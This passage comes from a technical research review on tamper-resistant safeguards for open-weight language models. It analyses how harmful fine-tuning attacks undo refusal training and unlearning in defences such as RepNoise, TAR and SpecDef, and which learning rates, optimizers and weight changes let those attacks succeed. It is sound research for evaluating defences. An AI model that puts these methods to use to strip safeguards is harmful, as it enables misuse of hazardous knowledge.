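A defender of the proximity explanation can reply that 510 small steps may not cover even a short distance. Rosati and colleagues did not report displacements for these runs, but their settings give a rough upper limit. By the earlier estimate for AdamW, the displacement is at most about the sum of the learning rates over all steps, multiplied by the square root of the number of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, that square root is about 89,600.

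The learning rate rose steadily over the first 10% of steps and then fell linearly. If it fell to zero at step 510, it averaged half its peak value. A full run at 10⁻⁶ could then move the weights at most

510 × ½ × 10⁻⁶ × 89,600 ≈ 23 units

For runs that ended early, the limit covers only the steps taken. At a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, TAR passed 60% after 66 steps. The learning rates over those steps add up to about 40 times the peak, which gives a limit of 36 units.

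| Learning rate | Limit for a full run | Undefended, at 60% | RepNoise, at 60% | TAR, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 23 | 6 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 | 4 | 7 | 42 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 183 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 228 | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 685 | 3 | 29 | 108 |

The reply works for TAR, because the model passed 60% at limits of 36 to 42 units at the three middle rates, and the slowest run could not have moved that far. TAR may have appeared strong at 10⁻⁶ only because the run ended too soon. A run of about 800 steps at that rate would have the same limit as the successful run at 10⁻⁵ and would help to decide between the explanations.

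For RepNoise, the reply is much weaker. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model passed 60% after moving at most 7 units, so weights that score 60% lie within that distance. The run at 10⁻⁶ could have moved three times as far, but it reached only 46.8%. Four of the other models that held out at 10⁻⁶ also passed 60% at 5 × 10⁻⁶, with their movement limited to between 7 and 21 units, depending on the model. A constant learning rate would change all these numbers but not the contrast between RepNoise and TAR.

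These are upper limits, and the slow runs may have moved much less. Rosati and colleagues report that when RepNoise and two other defences held, training entered a region where the gradient was small and the loss stopped changing. AdamW normally compensates for small gradients by dividing by their recent size, but it adds a small constant, here 10⁻⁸, to the divisor, so its steps shrink once a weight's gradient is about that small. In a model with eight billion weights, this happens when the length of the whole gradient falls to about 0.001. If this stopped the slow runs, the flat loss protected the model rather than the distance to unsafe weights.

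Noisy gradients could also make steps cancel out, but larger batches, which reduce the noise, did not noticeably weaken most of the defences. Rounding is another possible explanation. If the researchers stored the weights in a 16-bit format, rounding would have erased many of the smallest updates, although the undefended model did learn at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

### From biology questions to refusals

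Relearning biology differs from losing refusals, so Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned RepNoise and TAR models on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. They stopped training each model once a classifier labeled more than 60% of its answers harmful.

TAR gave little protection here. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 58.1% of its answers were harmful by the end of the run, just below the 60% threshold. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it crossed the threshold after 103 steps, compared with 96 for an undefended model. RepNoise did much better at the lowest rate, where 9.8% of answers were harmful after a reported 2,597 steps, but at 5 × 10⁻⁶ it crossed the threshold after 216 steps.

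The RepNoise result may be strong evidence for reachability, but that depends on how long the slow run lasted. The slow run could have moved the weights by about 116 units, while the successful run could have moved them by at most 97, even at its full learning rate from the first step. But the described procedure, one pass over 6,000 examples in batches of six, would take only 1,000 steps. If the slow run was that short, it could have moved the weights by at most about 45 units, and the result would not count against proximity.

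The learning rate can't account for every difference between the 2024 and 2026 results. RepNoise held at 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 10,000 harmful examples in 2024, but at the same rate in 2026 it passed 60% after 63 steps, or about 380 examples. The later test also used a Llama-3 model instead of Llama-2 and a different way of turning classifier scores into a result, and either change could matter.

### Other optimizers

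Rosati and colleagues repeated the biology test on six defended models with the optimizers Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight, so they can take relatively longer steps in flat directions.

With Sophia, all six models passed 60% in fewer than 100 steps at one of the learning rates tested. With AdaHessian, three passed it that quickly, two needed an average of at least 120 steps, and TAR never passed 60%. Muon was much less effective, but at two of its three learning rates even the undefended model usually fell short of 60%, so those rates may have been too low. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the defences probably work by making the loss flat in the directions that harmful training needs. If so, the defences affect reachability, because a flat loss slows training without moving unsafe weights farther away.

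The TAR results show most clearly that the optimizer affects where training ends up. Starting from the same weights, the TAR model relearned the biology with Sophia at its lowest learning rate, but not with AdaHessian. In every AdaHessian run, its score stayed at 25% to 28%, close to guessing, and its perplexity doubled, a sign that it was losing its general abilities. Without measured displacements, we can't tell whether the two optimizers moved the weights equally far.

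### Testing how long safeguards last

Before the 2026 sweep, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) had used several case studies to caution against relying on these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Rosati and colleagues adopted some of that study's improvements to testing, including shuffling the training data differently for each random seed.

More recent tests search for the attack settings that do the most damage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models against nine kinds of attack, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. It counted only settings that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, to exclude attacks that broke the model. Every model's score on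 harmful requests rose above 0.74 under at least one attack.

The published TAR model's worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, against about 45% for the undefended model. Specific and convincing answers also raise the harmfulness score, so TAR's lower score may partly reflect lost ability rather than more refusals. The gap was much larger with a second automatic grader, which gave average scores after malicious attacks of 0.41 for the TAR model and 0.76 for the undefended model.

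Hossain and colleagues also tuned a version of TAR against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The tuned defence lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score after this attack from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the defence kept the score below 0.82. The weak attack was no longer than the attacks simulated during TAR's training, which suggests that TAR mainly protects against attacks similar to those.

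Searching for the worst case is the right way for a developer to decide whether to publish a model, but it reveals little about why a safeguard fails. The highest score after 40 trials doesn't show which settings left the safeguard intact or how far the weights moved in each trial. *TamperTest* records more by measuring safety throughout fine-tuning and combining the measurements into a "tamper resistance integral". Plotting the same measurements against how far the weights have moved, at several learning rates, would show whether a safeguard fails at a fixed distance or whether that distance depends on the path training takes.

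## Changing the curvature while keeping the model's behaviour the same

Defences such as TAR and RepNoise change a model's behaviour and its weights together, so it's hard to tell which change slows fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef (Spectral Deformation) instead rewrites a model's weights so that its outputs stay almost identical while its loss becomes far more sharply curved. If the rewritten model then responds differently to fine-tuning, a difference in behaviour can't be the reason.

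### Stretching a matrix and undoing the stretch

A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. In the decomposition θ = UΣVᵀ, V holds the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a number α, which turns Σ into Σ̃. It then inserts a new layer that shrinks the same directions by α:

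(U Σ Σ̃⁻¹ Uᵀ) × (U Σ̃ Vᵀ) = U Σ Vᵀ = θ

Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. With α = 1,000, SpecDef changes the 3 to 3,000, and the new layer divides that direction by 1,000. Together, the changed matrix and the new layer compute what the original matrix did, apart from rounding errors.

This method deliberately uses the rescaling freedom that Dinh and colleagues described. No activation function separates the new layer from the old one, so the method also works in networks without rectifiers. In most of their language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. No score on four standard tests of general ability moved by more than one point at α = 1,000, 100,000 or one billion.

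### From weight matrices to the Hessian

The Hessian divides into blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices, and its largest singular value is at least as large as that of any block. Theorem 3 in the SpecDef paper concerns a block that is a product of three matrices, A, B and C, where B is one of the network's weight matrices. In that case,

σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(B) · σₛ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

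Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, and σᵣ and σₛ are its r-th and s-th largest, with r and s chosen to maximise the right-hand side. The cosines measure how well the strong directions of neighbouring matrices line up. If either cosine is zero, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. With the other factors fixed, multiplying B's largest singular value by 1,000 raises the bound 1,000-fold.

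But the other factors don't stay the same in the block that Rosati and colleagues use to prove that SpecDef works. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by four weights in turn: a = 1, b = 1,000, e = 0.001 and c = 1. The inflated weight is b, and e compensates for it. The proof uses the second derivative of the output with respect to a and c, the weights on either side of the pair. That derivative equals b × e, which is still 1.

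The conclusion still holds if the proof uses a block that includes the new layer. The second derivative with respect to a and e is b × c, or 1,000. Rosati and colleagues measured such a block in their numerical checks on tiny networks. When they raised a middle matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000, the Hessian's largest singular value rose from about 1.5 to 580 on average. The loss can curve more than the output. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature along e is (a × b × c)², or one million.

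### Steep and flat directions

High curvature does not slow training by itself. Take a loss with two independent directions, x and y, and curvatures of 10,000 and 1:

loss = ½ (10,000x² + y²)

Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η and y by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. If η is above 0.0002, x grows in magnitude at every step. At η = 0.0001, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to fall tenfold.

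If the curvature along y is also raised to 10,000, the loss is steeper than before, but the same learning rate takes both x and y to zero in a single step. The earlier slow training came from poor conditioning, the 10,000-to-1 ratio between the curvatures. Rosati and colleagues fix the smaller curvature at 1 and raise the larger one in their two-dimensional illustration, so steepness and conditioning change together.

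SpecDef makes conditioning worse because it steepens only a few directions. Rosati and colleagues confirmed this in a network small enough to compute the whole Hessian, where a few directions became extremely steep while most stayed fairly flat. The largest entries were off the Hessian's diagonal, linking different weights, so an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight separately can't fully correct for them.

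### Collapse at high multipliers, faster training at low ones

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned SpecDef models with AdamW at the five learning rates they had used for TAR and RepNoise. The biology runs started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned the material, and the harmful runs from an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average number of steps before a run either passed 60% on its test or collapsed, meaning its perplexity doubled.

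| Learning rate | Biology, α = 1 | Biology, α = 10,000 | Harmful, α = 1 | Harmful, α = 1,000 | Harmful, α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 120 | 13, all collapsed | 293 | 33, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 | 10, all collapsed | 96 | 13, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 | 10, all collapsed | 76 | 13, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 10, all collapsed | 63 | 13, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
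| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 | 10, all collapsed | 40 | 10, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |

Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a successful defence, because an attacker wants a model that works. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to publish weights. But a collapse within 13 steps shows that the learning rate was too high for the new curvature, and training at a suitable rate might still be fast.

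The four-weight example suggests why AdamW fails so suddenly. AdamW moves e by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. With α = 1,000, a step of 10⁻⁵ changes e from 0.001 to 0.00101 and the output by 1%. With α = 1,000,000, e is 10⁻⁶, so a step of 10⁻⁶ can double the output or reduce it to zero. In a large matrix, thousands of small changes can add up, which may be why α = 10,000 was enough in the biology runs.

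There is also some evidence of slow learning. At α = 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the three biology runs lasted 176 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 288. These figures are possible only if two runs stopped at step 10 and the third lasted all 510 steps. The spread of the scores implies that the long run never reached 60%, whereas the same model without SpecDef reached it in 120 steps.

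A toy experiment gives better evidence, because Rosati and colleagues retuned the learning rate after applying SpecDef. They trained a tiny network to separate two intertwined spirals of points. With Adam, the best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and the network's accuracy after 1,000 passes over the data fell from 81% to 65%.

Lowering the learning rate was enough to defeat SpecDef in some image tests. These tests used LoRA to try to restore Van Gogh's style to a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had lost the ability to imitate it. With α = 10,000, SpecDef hindered this at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, but at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ the protected model recovered the style about as well as an unprotected one had. With α = one billion, the protection held at all five rates tested. The language-model tests went no lower than 10⁻⁶ because ordinary models learned too little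 below that rate, but a lower rate may suit a more sharply curved model.

At low multipliers, SpecDef can speed up harmful fine-tuning. In the table, the number of steps falls from 293 to 33 at the lowest learning rate, but some of those runs collapsed, and the classifier sometimes labels garbled text as harmful. The result for RepNoise is clearer because none of the three runs with SpecDef added at α = 1,000 collapsed. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, their share of harmful answers reached 70.5% in an average of 40 steps, compared with 9.8% after a full run without SpecDef.

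Optimizers that take account of curvature did not prevent training from collapsing at high multipliers. In the biology test, every Sophia run collapsed at α = 1,000 and every AdaHessian run at α = 10,000. Muon lasted longest, and its runs did not all collapse until α = 100,000. At α = 1,000, SpecDef even sped Muon up, cutting the average number of steps to 60% from 316 to 140 at the highest learning rate tested.

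Rosati and colleagues say the failures occur because SpecDef also makes the Hessian change faster as the weights move. An optimizer can correct for the curvature at its current position, but the curvature may be very different after one step. Muon may have lasted longer because it spreads each step evenly over a matrix's directions, so less of the step falls on the few that SpecDef inflates.

SpecDef hinders harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training with an overhead that grows linearly with model size, so they recommend SpecDef for protecting safeguards from accidental damage but not from determined attackers.

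### Same behaviour, different distances

Before fine-tuning, a model and its SpecDef version assign almost the same probability to every token, so the KL divergence between them is close to zero. Yet when fine-tuned, the original trains normally, while the SpecDef version collapses or trains several times faster. The number of training steps between a safe model and an unsafe one therefore can't depend only on how similar their outputs are.

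In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) found a milder mismatch between test scores and other properties. They traced a path through parameter space between two unlearned models. Scores for forgotten and retained knowledge barely changed along this path, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100.

However, the SpecDef experiment also changes distances because it rescales weights, as in the earlier two-weight example. If the four-weight network becomes unsafe when its output reaches 2, e only has to rise by 0.001, whereas before SpecDef a single weight would have had to rise by 1.

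The proximity explanation can therefore explain why harmful fine-tuning is faster at α = 1,000, because SpecDef has brought unsafe weights closer. The results at α = 1,000,000 are harder to explain this way, because unsafe weights should be closer still, yet training reached no working unsafe model at any of the five rates. Broken models also come closer, and steps of a fixed length overshoot the narrow region in between.

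This is evidence against the strong form of the proximity explanation, but it is not decisive, because Rosati and colleagues did not measure the distances, and in a full-size matrix the distances shrink only for changes that act through the inflated directions.

Rosati and colleagues also applied SpecDef to a model that had not unlearned the biology, and the results were similar. They infer that the starting distance from the harmful objective makes little difference. But they varied the model's starting test score rather than a measured distance between weights. Runs that collapse within about ten steps would look alike from almost any starting point.

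### Flattening the loss

Other researchers have tried to protect models by making the loss flatter. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used sharpness-aware minimization, a method first developed to help networks perform well on new data. Unlearning normally minimizes a "forget loss", which is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, plus a second loss that preserves everything else. Fan and colleagues replaced the forget loss with its worst value within a distance ρ of the current weights:

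minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

For small ρ, the worst move goes straight up the slope, so the first term is approximately

L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

The extra term penalizes a steep slope. If relearning simply reverses the forget loss, it also starts with a smaller gradient when the slope is flatter.

Fan and colleagues argue that this training also drives the curvature in the gradient's direction towards zero, but their derivation doesn't show this. Even without the retain loss, only the gradient plus ρ times the curvature term has to be zero at the minimum, so the two can cancel without either being zero.

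Their method also fits both explanations of fragility. The formula is meant to keep the knowledge out of reach within a radius ρ, a goal about distance, but training achieves it by changing the slope. They report more resistance to relearning on several tests. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that handle images as well as text.

Rosati and colleagues found that the sharpness term had only a small benefit when they tested it at several learning rates. They compared two models unlearned with negative preference optimization, one with the term and one without. This method treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, neither model reached 60% on the biology test in 510 steps, and they finished at 45.6% with the term and 50.6% without it. At rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the model with the term took 43 to 73 steps to reach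 60%, and the other took 40 to 66.

### Slowing relearning through conditioning

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to make relearning slow by design. Their "relearning convergence delay" adds up how far the loss on the forgotten data remains above its minimum throughout retraining. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they derive

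delay ≤ (largest curvature ÷ smallest curvature) × (starting loss − minimum loss)

The unlearning method raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, shrinks the weights and adds noise to them. It also trains on the remaining data to preserve other abilities. These steps also move the weights, so a longer delay under this method would not show that conditioning was the cause.

Raising an upper limit on the delay doesn't guarantee a longer delay. Suppose training starts at x = 0.01 and y = 0 in the loss with curvatures of 10,000 and 1. The starting loss is 0.5, and Tran and Woo's limit is 5,000. At a learning rate of 0.0001, training finishes in one step, and the delay is 0.5. If training starts at x = 0 and y = 1 instead, the starting loss and the limit are the same, but the delay is about 2,500.

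*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes the same general point about earlier defences based on the ratio of curvatures. The ratio is also hard to apply to a large network, where many curvatures are zero or negative.

What matters is whether relearning has to travel along the flat directions. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for such directions in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They split the activations into perpendicular components and ranked them by variance, the amount each component varied across the forgotten text. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the few components with the most variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning recovers after T steps is

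recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. A component with 10,000 times less variance takes 10,000 times as many steps to recover, the same ratio as in the two-direction example.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the high-variance components before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning had to act on the others. They evaluated this with questions about cyberattacks, retraining the model on 80% of the forgotten material and testing it on the rest. The model scored 57.6% before unlearning. One standard unlearning method lowered the score to 27.3%, but retraining raised it back to 55.8%. With their change alone, the score after retraining was still 52.0%.

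A related technique that removes high-variance components from the gradients reduced it to 37.2%. The two together reduced it to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Choosing the directions carefully can help. But the formula assumes a fixed step size, and an optimizer that takes longer steps in flat directions could recover the knowledge sooner.

Conditioning could also let a defender slow harmful training without slowing other training, a distinction SpecDef does not make. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) analyses a simple case in which only a linear layer on top of a model's features is trained. In this case, the curvatures depend on how the features line up with the directions in which the data varies. The same features can therefore give poor conditioning on harmful data and good conditioning on other data, but only if the two kinds of data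 vary in different directions.

### Why steepening and flattening can both help

Steepening and flattening can have the same effect on conditioning. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and harmful training has to move the weights along the flatter one. The table shows how many steps plain gradient descent takes to reduce the error in that direction to a tenth, with the learning rate set to one divided by the largest curvature.

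| Change to the loss | Steep direction | Needed direction | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | About 230 |
| Steepen the steep direction | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | About 23,000 |
| Flatten the needed direction | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | About 23,000 |
| Flatten both equally | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | About 230 |
| Steepen the needed direction | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second row describes SpecDef at high multipliers, and the third describes defences that flatten the loss for harmful training. Making the whole loss flatter achieves nothing, because an attacker can raise the learning rate to match (fourth row). The last row may explain why SpecDef sped up harmful fine-tuning at low multipliers. It steepened directions that training needed, but not enough to make the steps unstable.

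Rosati and colleagues examined earlier defences and found support for this account. The defended models' singular values closely matched those of the ordinary model, so the defences had not worked by inflating these values. Rosati and colleagues then applied SpecDef with a small multiplier to models that had stayed below 60% for 510 steps. After this change, the RepNoise model passed 60% after an average of 26 steps, and the sharpness-aware model after 70.

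The ordinary model also trained faster, taking 20 steps instead of 100, so a small multiplier speeds up training in general. But the seven defended models' advantage over the ordinary one fell from more than 400 steps to between 3 and 53 for six of them and 176 for the seventh. A defence that flattens the loss fails once the updates are effectively large enough. One that steepens it can fail with small enough updates, as happened in the Van Gogh runs at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷.

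## Moving the weights farther away on purpose

A more direct test of the proximity explanation is to push a model's weights away from their old values and see whether fine-tuning takes longer to restore the old behaviour. Researchers have tried this with models that have unlearned particular knowledge.

Unlearning is a fair proxy for refusal training because both modify a finished model with a fairly short round of extra training, and further training on unrelated data can undo both. But unlearning aims to remove knowledge, and a model that has actually lost knowledge can recover it only from new data. Refusal training aims to change behaviour and leaves the knowledge in place, so a model can start complying again without learning any new facts. Moving the weights farther away may therefore protect unlearning better than it protects refusals.

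### Forgotten images that come back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers because these are small enough to retrain from scratch. A model retrained without the unwanted images shows what perfect unlearning would look like. Retraining a large language model for this comparison would cost far too much.

Their main experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They tried to make the network forget 500 unusual images of airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network recognizes an ordinary airplane even without training on that image. The retrained network classified slightly under half of the 500 correctly.

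Several unlearning methods also lowered accuracy on these images to about 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for ten passes on only the retained images, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed just below 50%, so the recovered accuracy must have come from something unlearning had left in the weights. Adding TAR as a second stage gave no extra protection.

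One plausible reason is that the original weights are at a low point of the loss on the retained images. Unlearning moves the network a little way up the slope, and more training on those images brings it back down to that point, where it also recognizes the forgotten images. In line with this, recovery was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on images the network had never seen.

### Distance and barriers as predictors

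If this account is right, a network that has moved far enough should settle at a different low point. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for signs of this in two ways. They measured the displacement between the original and unlearned weights, and they tested linear mode connectivity, which asks whether the loss stays low along the straight line between two models. The points on that line are

θ(t) = (1 − t) × original weights + t × unlearned weights

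with t running from 0 to 1. If the loss rises in the middle, a barrier separates the two models.

The methods that failed worst had moved the weights least. One of them, SCRUB, pushes the network's outputs on the forgotten images away from their old values. No barrier separated its weights from the original ones. Methods that kept shrinking the weights while training on retained images moved them farther and resisted relearning better. Barriers separated these networks, and the retrained one, from the original.

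Siddiqui and colleagues turned these observations into three new methods:

- **Weight Distortion** adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by training on the retained images. For 11 million weights, the noise alone gives a displacement of about 66.
- **Weight Dist Reg** rewards distance directly. It minimizes the loss on the retained images minus a term that grows with the displacement from the original weights.
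- **Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning** builds a barrier. It raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights while keeping the loss on retained images low at the current weights.

The first two methods resisted relearning much better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. The third built a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights less, and it gave less protection. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider distance the more reliable predictor of resistance to relearning, although the barrier method did well on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images.

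The number of unlearning passes also affected the results. The table compares Weight Distortion with an older method that trains on the retained images with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

| Method | Unlearning passes | Forgotten images, before relearning | Forgotten images, after relearning | Test accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
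| Weight decay | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Longer training with weight decay presumably moved the weights farther, and the network then recovered less. But it had also forgotten more before relearning began, so the added distance may not be the reason. The methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest test accuracy. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same settings to ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg no longer prevented relearning. They suspect the settings did not suit the larger network.

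All the relearning runs used the same small learning rate. Tests of TAR and RepNoise showed that a safeguard can hold at one rate and fail at another, so testing a range of rates would make the case for distance stronger.

### Noise and repair in language models

Noise followed by repair also helps language models. UNDO, the method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), starts with ordinary unlearning, then shrinks the weights and can add noise to them. It then trains the damaged model to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned one. UNDO made two standard unlearning methods more resistant to relearning the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP tests. It also lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average.

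These results fit the distance explanation, but they also fit two others. Tran and Woo, whose method also shrinks the weights and adds noise, argue that networks are usually worse conditioned when newly initialized than after training, so moving the weights back towards a random start should slow relearning. Noise may also destroy the stored information and add distance only as a side effect. Noise followed by repair should help under all three explanations, so its success can't show which one is right.

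### A weight that gets no gradient

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that resistance depends on which weights unlearning changes. Their argument begins with a single layer, which computes each output i from its inputs x:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + …

By the chain rule, the gradient for one weight is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) × xⱼ

When input xⱼ is zero, the gradient for its weight is zero too, however high the loss is. Suppose an input is 2 on forgotten text and 0 on all other text, and unlearning changes its weight from 0.5 to 0. On forgotten text, the input used to add 1 to the output and now adds nothing. Training on other text can't restore the weight, because its gradient is zero at every step. If the input were nonzero on that text too, the weight would get a gradient, and training could move it back.

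The argument has limits. Training could rebuild the knowledge through other weights, and an attacker with some of the forgotten text would make the zero input nonzero again. Inputs in a language model are also rarely exactly zero. With plain gradient descent, an input a thousand times smaller moves the weight a thousand times less. AdamW largely removes that difference, so it can move the weight almost as far as its neighbours, though not necessarily back towards its old value.

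### The forget-retain alignment gap

To turn the argument into a score, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues run the original model on some forgotten and some retained text. For each input j, they record its typical size on the forgotten text, fⱼ, and on the retained text, rⱼ. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each weight then gets two importance values:

forget importance = |Wᵢⱼ| × fⱼ / rⱼ

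retain importance = |Wᵢⱼ| × rⱼ / fⱼ

The forget-retain alignment gap compares these values with the squared change that unlearning made to each weight:

gap = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)

Here cos is the cosine similarity across all the weights. A high gap means unlearning changed mostly the weights that matter for the forgotten text. The score doesn't depend on the total size of the change, and calculating it doesn't require a relearning run.

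Forget-Retain Pruning applies the same idea. It zeroes the 3% of feed-forward weights that rank highest on a combination of high forget importance, low retain importance and large size.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested both on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented people. They measured extraction strength, which is near 1 if a model can reproduce a forgotten answer with almost no help and near 0 if it can't complete one. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three sizes of forgotten set. The last column gives the rise in extraction strength after one pass of training on forgotten and retained text together. Utility summarizes performance on everything else. A model that never saw the forgotten text has a utility of 0.658.

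| Method | Displacement | Alignment gap (× 100) | Utility before relearning | Rise after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.584 | 0.358 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.663 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.664 | 0.700 |
| Selective Pruning | 192 | 0.941 | 0.589 | 0.257 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 182 | 3.538 | 0.499 | 0.079 |

Gradient difference raises the loss on forgotten text and lowers it on retained text, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on forgotten text. These two methods and negative preference optimization make dense updates, which change many weights slightly. Selective Pruning removes whole neurons that are more active on the forgotten text.

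Distance alone can't explain the differences in relearning in the table. RMU and negative preference optimization moved the weights equally far, but the RMU model relearned more than three times as much. Selective Pruning moved the weights over a hundred times farther than negative preference optimization did, but its model relearned slightly more.

### What the correlations show

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used rank correlation to compare how well the alignment gap and distance predicted relearning. A value of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always relearned less. Across 30 unlearned models, the correlation was −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance. They also left out the six models made with their own pruning method, because it targets the same weights that count toward the score. For the remaining 24, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

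These samples are effectively smaller than they look because the 24 models come from only four unlearning methods, each applied to two base models and three sizes of forgotten set, with a single random seed. The relearning data also included the forgotten text, and the zero-gradient argument is weakest in that case.

A more serious problem is that the reported correlations for the alignment gap, −0.78 and −0.74, can't be reproduced from the individual model scores listed in the paper. Recalculating from those scores gives the same −0.36 and −0.10 for distance, but only about −0.6 and −0.3 for the alignment gap. The listed scores are rounded, which creates ties, but no way of breaking those ties makes the correlations as strong as reported. The alignment gap still correlates more strongly than distance, but by a smaller margin than the paper reports.

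Most of the remaining correlation comes from the difference between pruning and dense updates. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates these two groups much better than it ranks dense methods. For the 18 models with dense updates, the listed scores give a correlation of about +0.1, so the alignment gap barely predicts which of them will relearn most.

Distance is a worse predictor of relearning in this group. Models whose weights had moved farther tended to relearn more, with a correlation of about +0.4. The size of the forgotten set may explain part of this, because models that had to forget more generally moved farther and also had more to recover. Even so, the strong form of the proximity explanation predicts the opposite.

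The linear mode connectivity result did not carry over to language models either. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found no barrier for 42 models unlearned with dense updates or Forget-Retain Pruning. The pruned models were more than 60 units from the original, so a model can move a long way without crossing a barrier.

### Distance without forgetting

Random noise shows most clearly why distance alone is a poor score. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved them by 404 units, compared with 443 for Forget-Retain Pruning on the same model. The noisy model's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks hardly changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and training on retained text did not raise it. The model would count as robust if judged by distance, but its accuracy didn't rise because it had never forgotten the material. Stronger noise ruined the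 TOFU models, yet they scored highest of all on distance.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a measure of how much unlearning changes a model's internal structure. Across 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with larger changes related to the forgotten topic recovered more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Versions that had barely changed had little to recover. Large changes to the model's general structure were a sign that the model had collapsed, not that it resisted relearning.

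Someone who thinks distance between weights protects a model can reply that a model should count as protected only if it has forgotten the material and still works. Siddiqui and colleagues measured both, so noise that moves the weights without removing the material doesn't refute their result. A better test is to compare working models whose weights have moved equally far.

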